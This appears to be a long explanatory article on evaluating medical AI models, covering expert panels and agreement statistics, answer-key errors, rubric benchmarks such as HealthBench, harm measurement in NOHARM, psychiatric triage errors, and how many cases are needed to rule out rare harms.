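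The researchers compared each clinician's answers with the committee's using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for close answers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The eight clinicians' scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Pooling all 240 of their ratings gave 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.67. Agreement among the eight clinicians was 0.44 on a related measure.

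If the researchers had used one of these eight clinicians as their standard instead of the committee, a model that gave exactly the committee's answers would have had a kappa anywhere from 0.15 to 0.93, depending on the clinician. One of the eight would have been an excellent standard, but nobody could have known which one without the committee's answers.

The result may exaggerate how much doctors' opinions differ. The committee calculated its answers carefully, and Ferreira Santos and colleagues note that doctors in routine practice often rely on rules of thumb. A clinician with a low kappa may therefore have estimated the answer instead of calculating it. None of the eight was wrong by two categories, and 30 patients is a small sample. But this task had a published formula, and there is little reason to expect one doctor to be a safer standard where no formula exists.

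GPT-4o did best, with a kappa of 0.69, and eight of the eleven models reached at least 0.52. (The paper's text gives the number as five, but its table lists eight.) Matching the average clinician was a fairly low standard here, because the average clinician agreed only moderately with the committee.

### When the case has no single answer

Adjudication can produce a single answer even when the case doesn't contain enough information to support one. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with photographs of skin conditions in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, and distinguished two reasons why doctors disagree. Doctors may make mistakes or misunderstand the task, and more or better-trained raters can reduce the resulting uncertainty. Or the photograph may fit several diagnoses, in which case extra raters won't help.

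In one example, six dermatologists listed possible diagnoses for a single case, most likely first. Three put hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first or joint first. Two put melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, first or joint first, and one of those two listed nothing else. Earlier studies had combined such lists by giving a diagnosis 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. If tied diagnoses each get full points, hemangioma gets 3.5 points and melanoma 3.33. The reference answer is therefore "hemangioma", and a study that accepts only the top diagnosis would mark "melanoma" wrong.

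Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to generate 1,000 verdicts that the panel might plausibly have reached, based on the dermatologists' lists. They then scored four image classifiers against all of these verdicts instead of a single reference answer. In at least a quarter of the cases, the top diagnosis varied noticeably between verdicts. A classifier's accuracy could differ by up to four percentage points between the most and least favorable verdicts, enough to change which of two similar systems looks better. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information and unclear images, and only a little to mistakes.

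A weakness of this method is that researchers must decide in advance how far to trust the raters, and the results depend on that choice. Stutz and colleagues therefore report results for a range of trust levels, which is honest but leaves the reader without a single score.

Forcing one answer can also reward overconfidence, as *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues. Suppose one model is certain that the dizzy man needs the emergency department, and another gives this a probability of 60%. If each model's score is the probability it gave to the majority answer, the first gets 1 and the second 0.6, even though only three of the five doctors (60%) chose the emergency department.

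Patients need advice even when the diagnosis is unclear, and doctors can agree on what to do without agreeing on what is wrong. For example, someone whose skin growth might be a melanoma should have it examined, even if it is probably a hemangioma. This is a good reason to write reference answers about actions instead of diagnoses. Stutz and colleagues grouped their 419 skin conditions into low, medium and high risk, because conditions in the same group call for similar advice. This made the reference answers more certain on average, but many cases still had no clear risk level.

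### Deference in group discussion

In a meeting, a junior doctor may defer to a professor because of the professor's seniority. Fitch and colleagues mention that general practitioners can be reluctant to speak on panels made up mainly of specialists. The Delphi method addresses this by keeping panelists anonymous, and Khodyakov and colleagues credit it with limiting groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities. But experts who never meet have less chance to question one another's reasons, and an anonymous panelist who learns that everyone else disagrees may still feel some pressure to conform.

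Fitch and colleagues argue that a good moderator can largely control the problem in a face-to-face meeting. They advise against asking an outlier "Why did you rate this differently from everybody else?" and suggest restraining a forceful panelist by avoiding eye contact and restating what others have said. Panelists give their second ratings individually, so one who kept quiet in the meeting can still record a disagreement.

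This is more reassuring for a moderated panel of nine than for a panel of three, such as the committee of cardiologists or the physicians who set the triage levels in a study of ChatGPT Health. Three people who talk until they agree may have no moderator or private second vote. A simple safeguard is to record independent answers first and report how many were settled by discussion. Ferreira Santos and colleagues did this, so readers can see that deference in the discussion could have decided at most 3 of the 30 answers.

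### Errors in answer keys

Reference answers can also be wrong, even in well-known tests. Developers have for years compared medical models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The team behind Google's Med-Gemini had at least three US physicians recheck each of MedQA's 1,273 test questions. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports that 3.8% lacked necessary information, such as a figure or a laboratory result, another 2.9% probably had the wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer.

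These percentages are small, but the differences between the best models were small too. Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on the full test and the previous best system scored 90.2%, a gap of about 11 questions. The answer key was probably wrong on about 37 questions. Removing the flawed questions raised Med-Gemini's score only to 91.8%, so most of its errors were on questions that the physicians considered sound. Even so, the figures imply that it missed the flawed questions about twice as often as the rest.

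The physicians who rechecked the questions also disagreed with each other. The figures above come from requiring a unanimous vote in each group of three physicians. With majority votes, the researchers would have discarded up to 20.9% of the questions, and the score would have risen to 92.9%. The number of questions judged bad therefore depends on how much agreement researchers require.

Some questions are so clearly flawed that a panel doesn't need to vote on them. For *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a practicing physician reviewed samples from four question sets, including MedQA. One question, from MedMCQA, asks for the correct blade angle in a dental cleaning procedure, but the answer options are "A", "B", "C" and "D", with no angles.

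### A model that is right where its panel is wrong

In a hypothetical test of 100 cases, the panel's answer is right for 90 patients and wrong for 10. Three models answer the same cases.

| Model | Patients it is right about | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100 | 90 |
| Makes the same 10 mistakes as the panel | 90 | 100 |
| Makes 10 mistakes, all on other patients | 90 | 80 |

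The perfect model loses ten points because the score measures agreement with the panel, and the panel is wrong about those ten patients. A model that is always right therefore can't score higher than the panel's own accuracy, and a model can exceed that score only by sharing some of the panel's mistakes. The second and third models are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 20 points. The researchers couldn't detect the problem from the scores alone and would conclude that the second model is the best.

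Developers who adjust a model to fit a panel's answers can push it toward the second row. After their first test, Mugu and colleagues revised their prompts until the models' answers stopped getting closer to the physicians'. Gemini went from matching the panel on 22 of the 44 cases to 38, LLaMA from 26 to 40, and ChatGPT from 27 to 39. In one case, a teacher has brought a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow. The original question was whether the surgeon could go ahead with a non-urgent operation, and Gemini answered yes. The revised question was whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no. That is surely the better answer, but the new wording strongly hints at it. If the panel had been wrong about a case, the same procedure would have steered the models toward its error. The improvement also may not carry over to new cases, because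 the researchers revised and tested the prompts on the same 44.

A model can also lose points for caution that a doctor might share. In the cardiovascular study, each model read every vignette in both Portuguese and English, giving 60 answers. GPT-5 declined to choose a category in four of them, all for vignettes that left out the patient's smoking status, which the SCORE2 formula requires. The researchers counted these as incorrect, which put its accuracy at 58%. Excluding them would raise it to 62.5%. The committee may have had good grounds for its answers, since some patients fall into the same category whether or not they smoke, but a panel can give credit for "I need to know more" only if it allows that as an answer.

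One way to look for a panel's mistakes is to have new experts review the cases where the model and panel differ, without telling them which answer came from which. This would show that the perfect model in the table was right, but it would find no errors in the second model, which never differs from the panel. The reviewers also need a random sample of cases where the model and panel agree. Reviewing only the disagreements biases the result in the model's favor, because its score can rise but never fall.

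Where a formula exists, researchers can run it independently. For the 20 patients to whom the SCORE2 formula applied, Ferreira Santos and colleagues entered the facts that each model had extracted from the vignettes into a SCORE2 calculator. Agreement with the committee rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for all eleven models, so most of the models' errors came from the calculation or from applying the thresholds. Six of the models reached exactly 0.90. This may mean that the calculator and the committee differed on the same one or two patients, either because the cardiologists considered other risk factors or because they made a mistake. The reference answers for those patients would be the first to recheck.

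Researchers can also estimate how high a competent human would score. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses cases that three dermatologists labeled separately, which lets the researchers leave one dermatologist out of the standard and compare that person with the models. If dermatologists match their colleagues on only 70% of cases, a model that scores 70% has not clearly failed. But requiring three separate opinions can shrink a test considerably. The researchers began with 318 suitable cases but could reconstruct each dermatologist's labels for only 78, and the dermatologists had been less confident about these than about the 240 excluded cases.

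A second panel, like the parallel panels in the RAND studies, can expose errors that only the first panel made. But neither a second panel nor a fresh review will catch a mistake that all the experts share, like the one the three dentists made about the aching jaw. Finding a shared mistake takes outside evidence, such as a brain scan of the dizzy man.

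## Rating scales and rubrics for free-text answers

Even when doctors agree on what a patient should do, researchers still need a way to score free-text advice. They can ask a doctor to rate an answer overall, rate several of its qualities separately, or choose between two answers. They can also check the answer against a rubric.

### Likert ratings

An overall Likert rating is quick, and it lets a doctor account for things nobody anticipated, such as an odd drug recommendation. But the rating alone doesn't show why the doctor gave it. A 3 out of 5 for a reply to a woman with an aching jaw could mean that the whole reply was mediocre, or that it was excellent except for wrongly sending her to the dentist.

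Asking about each quality separately helps show where answers are strong and where they are weak. The clinicians who graded Med-PaLM answered twelve questions about each reply, on topics such as scientific consensus, possible harm, missing content and bias. Med-PaLM nearly matched answers written by clinicians on consensus, but the graders found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of its answers and 1.4% of the clinicians'.

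A doctor who likes a clear, kind reply may also rate it higher for accuracy, even when the form asks about each quality separately. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it can make one doctor's five ratings closer to a single overall opinion than to five separate judgments. To limit this, researchers can give each quality to a different grader, or replace "how accurate is this, from 1 to 5?" with a factual question such as "does it send the patient to the emergency department?"

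When answers are graded on factual yes-or-no criteria, a model can rank very differently on different qualities. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) used such criteria to score 18 models on health consultations in Japanese. GPT-6-Luna ranked first for communication and 14th for completeness. A language model did the grading, so these results aren't evidence of how doctors would grade the answers.

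### Choosing between two answers

A doctor may find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score each one. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with two medical models from the company John Snow Labs on 500 new test cases. Doctors who didn't know which model had written each answer gave their preferences on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. They preferred the smaller medical model 45% to 92% more often than GPT-4o. If they always preferred one answer, "92% more often" would mean they chose the medical model about 66% of the time and GPT-4o about 34%.

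The models did about equally well on open-ended medical questions, the task closest to giving advice. Three of the four authors work for John Snow Labs, so an independent replication would be useful.

Preferences are good for detecting small differences, but they are only relative. If both replies sent the woman with the aching jaw to the dentist, a doctor would still prefer one, perhaps for its tone. A model's win rate also depends on its opponent, so 66% against GPT-4o can't be compared with 66% against a newer model. A simple remedy is to also ask whether each answer would be acceptable on its own.

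### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 distinct rubric criteria. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. Some are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. Each ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply.

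Each conversation's rubric gives positive points for things a good reply should contain and negative points for errors and dangers. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met. A negative criterion is met when the reply contains the fault.

As Hisada and colleagues describe it, the score for a conversation is:

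**points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available**

An invented rubric for the woman with the aching jaw shows how this works. Reply A says her heart may be the cause, but tells her to drive herself to the emergency department. Reply B also mentions the heart and lists the symptoms that should make her call an ambulance, but otherwise advises her to see a dentist this week.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
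|---|---|---|---|
| Sends her to an emergency department now | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Names the heart as a possible cause | +5 | Met | Met |
| Lists symptoms that call for an ambulance | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Tells her to drive herself | −8 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | **out of 20** | **7 (35%)** | **10 (50%)** |

Reply A gets 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of 20, or 35%. Reply B scores higher, although it is the one that could kill her. The rubric is missing a penalty for delaying care. A 10-point penalty would lower Reply B's score to 0%.

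A score can also be negative. A reply that met only the last criterion would get −8/20, or −40%. HealthBench includes negative scores when it averages over conversations and sets only a negative final average to zero, whereas LiveMedBench sets each negative case score to zero before averaging. A model that scored 80% on one case and −40% on another would average 20% under HealthBench's rule and 40% under LiveMedBench's. Comparing percentages from different benchmarks therefore requires checking which rule each one uses.

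HealthBench's subsets also illustrate the ceiling effect, where most answers score so near the top that the instrument can't separate them. In 2025, OpenAI published scores for seven of its models. The scores ranged only from 82.6% to 92.8% on HealthBench Consensus, a version with criteria that at least two physicians had validated, but from 0% to 31.6% on HealthBench Hard. Using harder cases is therefore one way to address a ceiling effect.

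### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests how models respond to clinicians instead of the public. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians of OpenAI's paper, the benchmark has 525 conversations chosen from a pool of 15,079, and 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed. Nearly half the conversations concern a patient's diagnosis or treatment, and most of the others involve medical writing or research.

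Every conversation went through three phases of review. One physician held the conversation with the model, wrote a rubric and rated the model's response from 1 to 7. A different physician then checked the conversation's realism and difficulty and the rubric's quality. In the final phase, reviewers resolved ambiguities and confirmed that the content was clinically accurate and relevant.

About a third of the conversations come from red teaming, in which physicians tried to make the model fail. In the rest, physicians used it for ordinary work. OpenAI also selected difficult conversations at about 3.5 times their natural rate.

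HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length because a long reply has more chances to meet a criterion. For example, a reply that listed thirty possible causes of jaw pain would include the heart and earn the points for naming it. The adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a reply of 5,000 characters loses 8.8 points out of 100. OpenMFM reports that raising a model's verbosity setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points before the adjustment. The penalty for that added length is 3.8 points, nearly all of the gain.

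The adjustment is fairly crude, since it lowers the score as much for 500 characters of padding as for 500 characters of necessary warnings. It also doesn't penalize a short list of bad guesses. A negative criterion for diagnoses that the facts don't support would address those more directly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, lists these length-adjusted scores:

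| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 52.1% |

The order of the top models is uncertain. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, and its score for Claude Fable 5 is 5.1 points below the 66.0% listed on LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*, a leaderboard of scores that developers report for their own models. That gap is about twice GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5. The companies may have used different settings or treated answer length differently. OpenAI also revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results on September 22 to correct a misconfiguration, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

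### Why the score is not an error rate

HealthBench Professional is weighted toward hard cases, so a model scores lower on it than it would in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's score of 63.4% therefore does not mean that it gets 37% of clinicians' questions wrong. Physicians also judged difficulty by how OpenAI's models performed, so the selected cases may be harder for those models than for competing ones.

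Partial credit can also make scores misleading about errors. A reply with no errors can lose half its points for leaving out something useful, and a reply with full marks can contain an error that no criterion covers.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often rubrics miss errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, without changing anything else. They then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the most common result was a tie.

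The researchers summarized the results with a statistic that is 1 if the original always scores higher and 0.5 if the rubric doesn't distinguish between the two versions. It was 0.599 for HealthBench and close to 0.5 for HealthBench Professional. One likely reason for the difference is that HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per conversation, while the HealthBench conversations in the study had more than eleven.

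Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses and numerical thresholds mattered, yet these were among the errors that the rubrics detected least often. This makes sense, because a physician writing a rubric can predict that a model might send a heart patient home, but can't list every wrong number the model might give for every drug. The errors were artificial, however, so the study doesn't show how often real answers contain errors that rubrics miss.

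Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, adding a criterion to the rubric for each known type of error, caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also flagged genuine studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. The second used software to check each claim in an answer against search results. Where the rubric had given the same score to an original answer and a version with an inserted error, this check caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. For now, such a check is probably more useful for showing doctors which claims to review than for scoring answers.

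### Vague and bundled criteria

The criterion "tells her to go to the emergency department now" leaves graders much less room to disagree than "conveys appropriate urgency", which makes each grader decide what counts as appropriate. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had language models look for such flaws in the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 flagged 40.7% as subjective, but a majority of five models flagged only 16.4%. A majority also judged 55.9% to be too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing. The models often disagreed about which criteria had a given flaw, and no clinicians checked their judgments, so the true rates are unknown.

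The evidence on bundled criteria, which put several requirements into one item, is stronger. If a 6-point criterion requires a reply to mention at least one of chest pain, breathlessness and fainting, a reply that mentions only chest pain gets all 6 points. If the criterion requires all three, a reply that mentions two gets nothing. With a separate 2-point criterion for each symptom, the two replies would get 2 and 4 points.

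Dixit and Hosseini split the bundles in this way and graded the same answers again. In conversations with "at least one of" criteria, splitting lowered the average score by 8.4 points with one grader and 15.9 with another. In conversations with "all of" criteria, splitting those raised the average by 18.9 points. These effects partly canceled out over the whole benchmark. Scores for six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and their ranking did not change.

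Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing each requirement as a separate item. That works for a list of warning signs, but not for alternatives. If a criterion accepts either calling an ambulance or having a neighbor drive the patient to the hospital, splitting it would halve the credit for an answer that gives good advice by recommending one of them. The researchers acknowledge that whoever wrote a combined criterion may have intended it that way, and that clinicians would have to judge whether the combined or split version is better.

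### Criteria from another country

Medical advice and the criteria for judging it depend on local emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines. *JHealthBench-L* adapts 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan. Hisada and colleagues compared this version with a plain machine translation of the same cases.

One case, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, concerns acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. This reply scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalized replies that didn't recommend aspirin, and 0.84 under the adapted rubric. The 18 models answered the case three times each. None of the 54 replies earned the 9 points for the emergency call under the translated rubric, while 48 did under the adapted one.

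The adapted version raised the models' mean score by only 0.027 and barely changed their ranking. But where the conversation was identical in both versions, the grader's verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% of unchanged criteria when the grader scored them again. A translated benchmark may therefore be good enough to rank models, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer would be safe in Japan.

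More than a third of the problems the team corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench and had nothing to do with Japan. One rubric both gave 7 points and took away 10 for telling the patient to stop a medication, apparently because nobody had reconciled the contributions of different physicians. Another subtracted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions.

A single physician reading a whole rubric at once has a good chance of noticing such contradictions, and this may take less effort than writing new criteria. In the Japanese project, a language model drafted the changes, and specialists had to rewrite only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. The model mostly added detail, while the physicians removed duplicates, split bundled criteria and changed the points.

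## Accuracy and safety as separate measurements

Two models give triage advice on the same 100 cases, ten of which are emergencies. On the other 90, their only mistakes are telling people to go to hospital when they don't need to.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Other cases given the right level of care | 88 of 90 | 75 of 90 |
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 85% |

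Model A is more accurate, but it misses five emergencies and Model B misses none. Model B also recommends 13 more needless hospital visits than Model A, or 2.6 for each additional emergency it catches. Anyone who thinks a missed emergency is worse than three needless visits should prefer Model B.

Real models can differ in the same way. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 4 Maverick chose the right level of urgency for 51.8% of cases and GPT-4o for 42.0%. But Llama 4 Maverick missed 6 of the 28 emergencies, while GPT-4o missed none.

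### Severity, likelihood, commission and omission

Severity of harm is how bad the result would be if the advice hurt the patient, and likelihood of harm is how probable that result is. Graders who can only mark whether an answer "could cause harm" can't record the two separately. For the woman with the aching jaw, taking ibuprofen could upset her stomach and waiting a week for the dentist could kill her, so a grader would have to tick "yes" for both pieces of advice.

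An error of commission is recommending something harmful, such as the wrong drug. An error of omission is leaving out something the patient needs, such as the instruction to go to the emergency department. Omissions are harder to notice, because a grader can see a wrong dose on the page but has to think of a missing blood test. A list of necessary actions, written in advance, helps graders catch omissions. Researchers usually ask doctors to rate the severity of errors, though some use juries of language models.

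### How NOHARM counts harm

Wu and colleagues designed NOHARM to count both kinds of error. They started with 16,399 electronic consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford Health Care and kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a specialist's reply. Three physicians picked 149 candidates, and any specialist reviewer could veto a case. The final 100 cases include ten from each of ten specialties. Reviewers made small changes or added missing details in 61% of cases. Each case also has ten altered versions, for a total of 1,100 items in the benchmark.

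Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, and a physician merged the duplicates. Three doctors then rated each remaining option, giving 12,747 ratings in total. They used a version of the RAND/UCLA scale that also grades harm. For an appropriate action, a 7 means that leaving it out would do mild harm, an 8 moderate harm and a 9 severe harm. The low end works the same way for harmful actions, down to 1 for those that could do severe harm. The scale does not grade harm for uncertain options.

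The three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options, and nearly identical for 84%. This is good evidence that the doctors agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on severity. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement, even though one doctor considers the omission mildly harmful and another considers it severely harmful. The figures also leave out the uncertain options, where disagreement is probably most common.

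Wu and colleagues count an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe, so an omission rated 9, 9 and 8 counts as moderate. This rule biases the count of severe errors downward. If each doctor independently recognizes a truly severe omission 80% of the time, all three recognize it only 51% of the time, while a majority recognizes it 90% of the time. The real undercount is probably smaller, because doctors are likely to agree about the most obvious dangers.

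### What NOHARM found

The researchers tested 47 language models and focused on 28 recent ones. In the July 2026 results, the share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system. (An earlier version put the maximum at 22.6%.) A control plan of doing nothing had a severe error in 37% of cases, about 1.5 times the worst system's rate.

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the dose and urgently referring her to an allergist, and the grading software found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an error of commission by advising her to go ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication, and it also omitted the referral.

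Across all the models, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. The method may account for some of this. Doctors can list the essential steps in a case fairly completely, but the software counts a harmful recommendation only if it matches a listed option, and a very unusual one might not. Longer answers also covered more of the necessary actions, so some omissions may be due to short answers rather than a lack of knowledge.

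Because omissions matter, a model can be too cautious about recommending things. In an earlier version of the study, Wu and colleagues used one prompt to instruct models to maximize benefit and minimize harm, and another to instruct them to limit their recommendations and "avoid harm at all costs". GPT-5, which already made few doubtful recommendations, became safer when the prompt encouraged it to recommend more, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made many doubtful recommendations, became less safe.

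Scores on other benchmarks are a poor guide to safety among the best models. Across all the models, a typical benchmark explained 53% of the variation in severe error rates, but among the top half it explained only 9%. Part of that drop is a statistical effect of the top models' scores being closer together, but the scores would still be little help to a hospital comparing the safety of two leading models.

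A more direct approach is to give safety its own score. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,069 questions, with 17 criteria for safety and 13 for effectiveness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.72 out of 1 for early detection of rare diseases but 0.25 for avoiding fatal drug interactions, a weakness that a single average would hide. The six models tested averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness, and they did worse in high-risk scenarios.

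These averages call for some caution. Different questions test accuracy and safety, so the safety questions may be harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.10 for diagnosing common conditions, which is so low that a technical fault seems likely. MedGPT scored highest, and its maker, Medlinker, employs several of the researchers.

### Doctors working with AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in April 2026 with 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they could use conventional resources such as web searches but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any resources they liked.

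The software that graded the models also scored the plans. The score combines how many of the necessary actions a plan includes with how many of its recommendations are appropriate. Severe errors weigh 24 times as much as mild ones and three times as much as moderate ones. The researchers chose these weights because they produced a stable ranking of models, so the weights aren't estimates of how much worse one harm is than another.

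Doctors scored higher when they had access to AI, but the improvement was small compared with the gap between unaided doctors and the best models working alone. Some doctors didn't use the AI at all, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did.

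Similarly, Bean and colleagues found that members of the public who used chatbots often left good advice from the chatbot out of their own answers. Some of the doctors' omissions may be harmless, since a busy doctor might not write down an obvious step but would still take it in the clinic. The study measured written plans and had no patients, so it can't show how often that happens.

### Under-triage and over-triage in psychiatric cases

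Under-triage can leave someone in danger without help, while over-triage wastes the time of patients and emergency departments and may lead people to ignore a chatbot's warnings. Combining the two into one error rate hides which problem a model has.

For the psychiatric test, two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a problem and a risk, such as psychosis with a risk of violence. GPT-5.4 wrote four vignettes for each combination, one at each level of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate emergency care. A psychiatrist checked all 112 vignettes. Another model turned each one into a message from the patient or someone close to them that included all the relevant facts. Fifteen chatbots then chose a level of urgency for each message.

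The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The other 763 of their 786 errors were over-triage, which occurred in 61% of non-emergencies. Dividing the 23 missed emergencies by all 1,674 completed trials would give a misleadingly low rate of 1.4%, because most of those trials weren't emergencies.

| Chatbot | Overall accuracy | Emergencies missed | Average error in levels of urgency |
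|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 71.8% | 1 of 26 | +0.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.8% | 6 of 28 | +0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.1% | 8 of 28 | +0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 0 of 28 | +0.61 |

A positive average error means a chatbot's advice was, on the whole, too urgent. Even Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, which together missed 14 of the 23 emergencies, had positive averages, because their many small errors toward caution outweighed the dangerous ones.

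The written explanations suggest that when chatbots missed emergencies, they often recognized that the person could no longer eat, drink or stay safe, but chose the lower level because the person wasn't suicidal or violent. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed the same case, a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and couldn't stay safe without supervision. In another case, Llama 4 Maverick advised assessment within 24 to 48 hours for someone who had tried to force their way into a neighbor's home with a hunting knife.

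The chatbots rated their confidence as "high" for all 23 of these errors, but they gave the same rating in 95.6% of all trials. At that rate, all 23 would be rated "high" about 36% of the time even if confidence were unrelated to errors, so this result is only weak evidence that the ratings were higher for wrong answers. A user can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to tell a safe answer from a dangerous one.

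Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, which suggests a trade-off, though it may be possible to reduce it. Most chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly well but set their thresholds too low. Weilnhammer and colleagues reinterpreted each chatbot's answers with its own rule, for example by treating "within 48 hours" as "within a week". On newly worded messages about the same cases, the rules raised the average accuracy of 13 chatbots from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none of the chatbots missed more emergencies. Nobody has yet shown that the rules work on new cases.

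The reference answers are also open to question, because GPT-5.4 wrote each vignette to fit a triage level chosen in advance. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes independently, and two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63.1% of the time. When the researchers instead counted a case as an emergency only if at least 75% of the raters did, the chatbots under-triaged 8.1% of emergencies. That rate is far below the 51.6% reported for ChatGPT Health in a different test.

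### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare harm

If a model makes no severe errors in 60 cases, its true rate of severe errors could still be almost 5%. At a rate of 5%, each case has a 95% chance of having no severe error, so the chance that all 60 have none is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, just below the 5% cutoff that researchers conventionally use to reject a possibility.

If a model makes no severe errors on *n* independent cases, the upper limit on its true rate of severe errors, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small rate *p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3.0/*n*. No severe errors on 60 cases gives a limit of 5%, and none on NOHARM's 100 original cases would give 3%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no severe errors. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 severe errors in every million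 conversations.

Seven of the 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study recognized all 28 emergencies. The rule of three puts the upper limit on each one's true miss rate at about 11%, and the slightly stricter method that Weilnhammer and colleagues used puts it at 12.3%. The study therefore can't show that any of the seven reliably recognizes psychiatric emergencies.

The rule requires independent cases, and asking the same questions again doesn't provide them. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent 13 chatbots the same messages three times, all three answers matched in 91.1% of cases. Rewording a case helps only a little more. Results for different versions of the same NOHARM case had correlations of 0.5 to 0.85. By the standard formula for clustered data, 1,100 items with that much correlation carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. Wu and colleagues allow for this in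 their confidence intervals, but a reader who sees "1,100 items" might overestimate the amount of evidence.

Comparing two models takes even more cases than ruling out a given error rate for one. Researchers would need roughly 23,500 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between severe error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%.

Testing only dangerous cases can considerably reduce the number of cases needed. If 2% of the messages a chatbot receives describe emergencies, and it catches all 60 emergencies in a test, its miss rate is at most about 5% of emergencies, or 0.1% of all messages. Testing 3,000 ordinary cases would give the same limit. But the limit from the 60 cases covers only missed emergencies and depends on knowing how common emergencies are. The test cases also have to resemble the emergencies people write about, including those they describe vaguely.

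### Potential harm and actual harm

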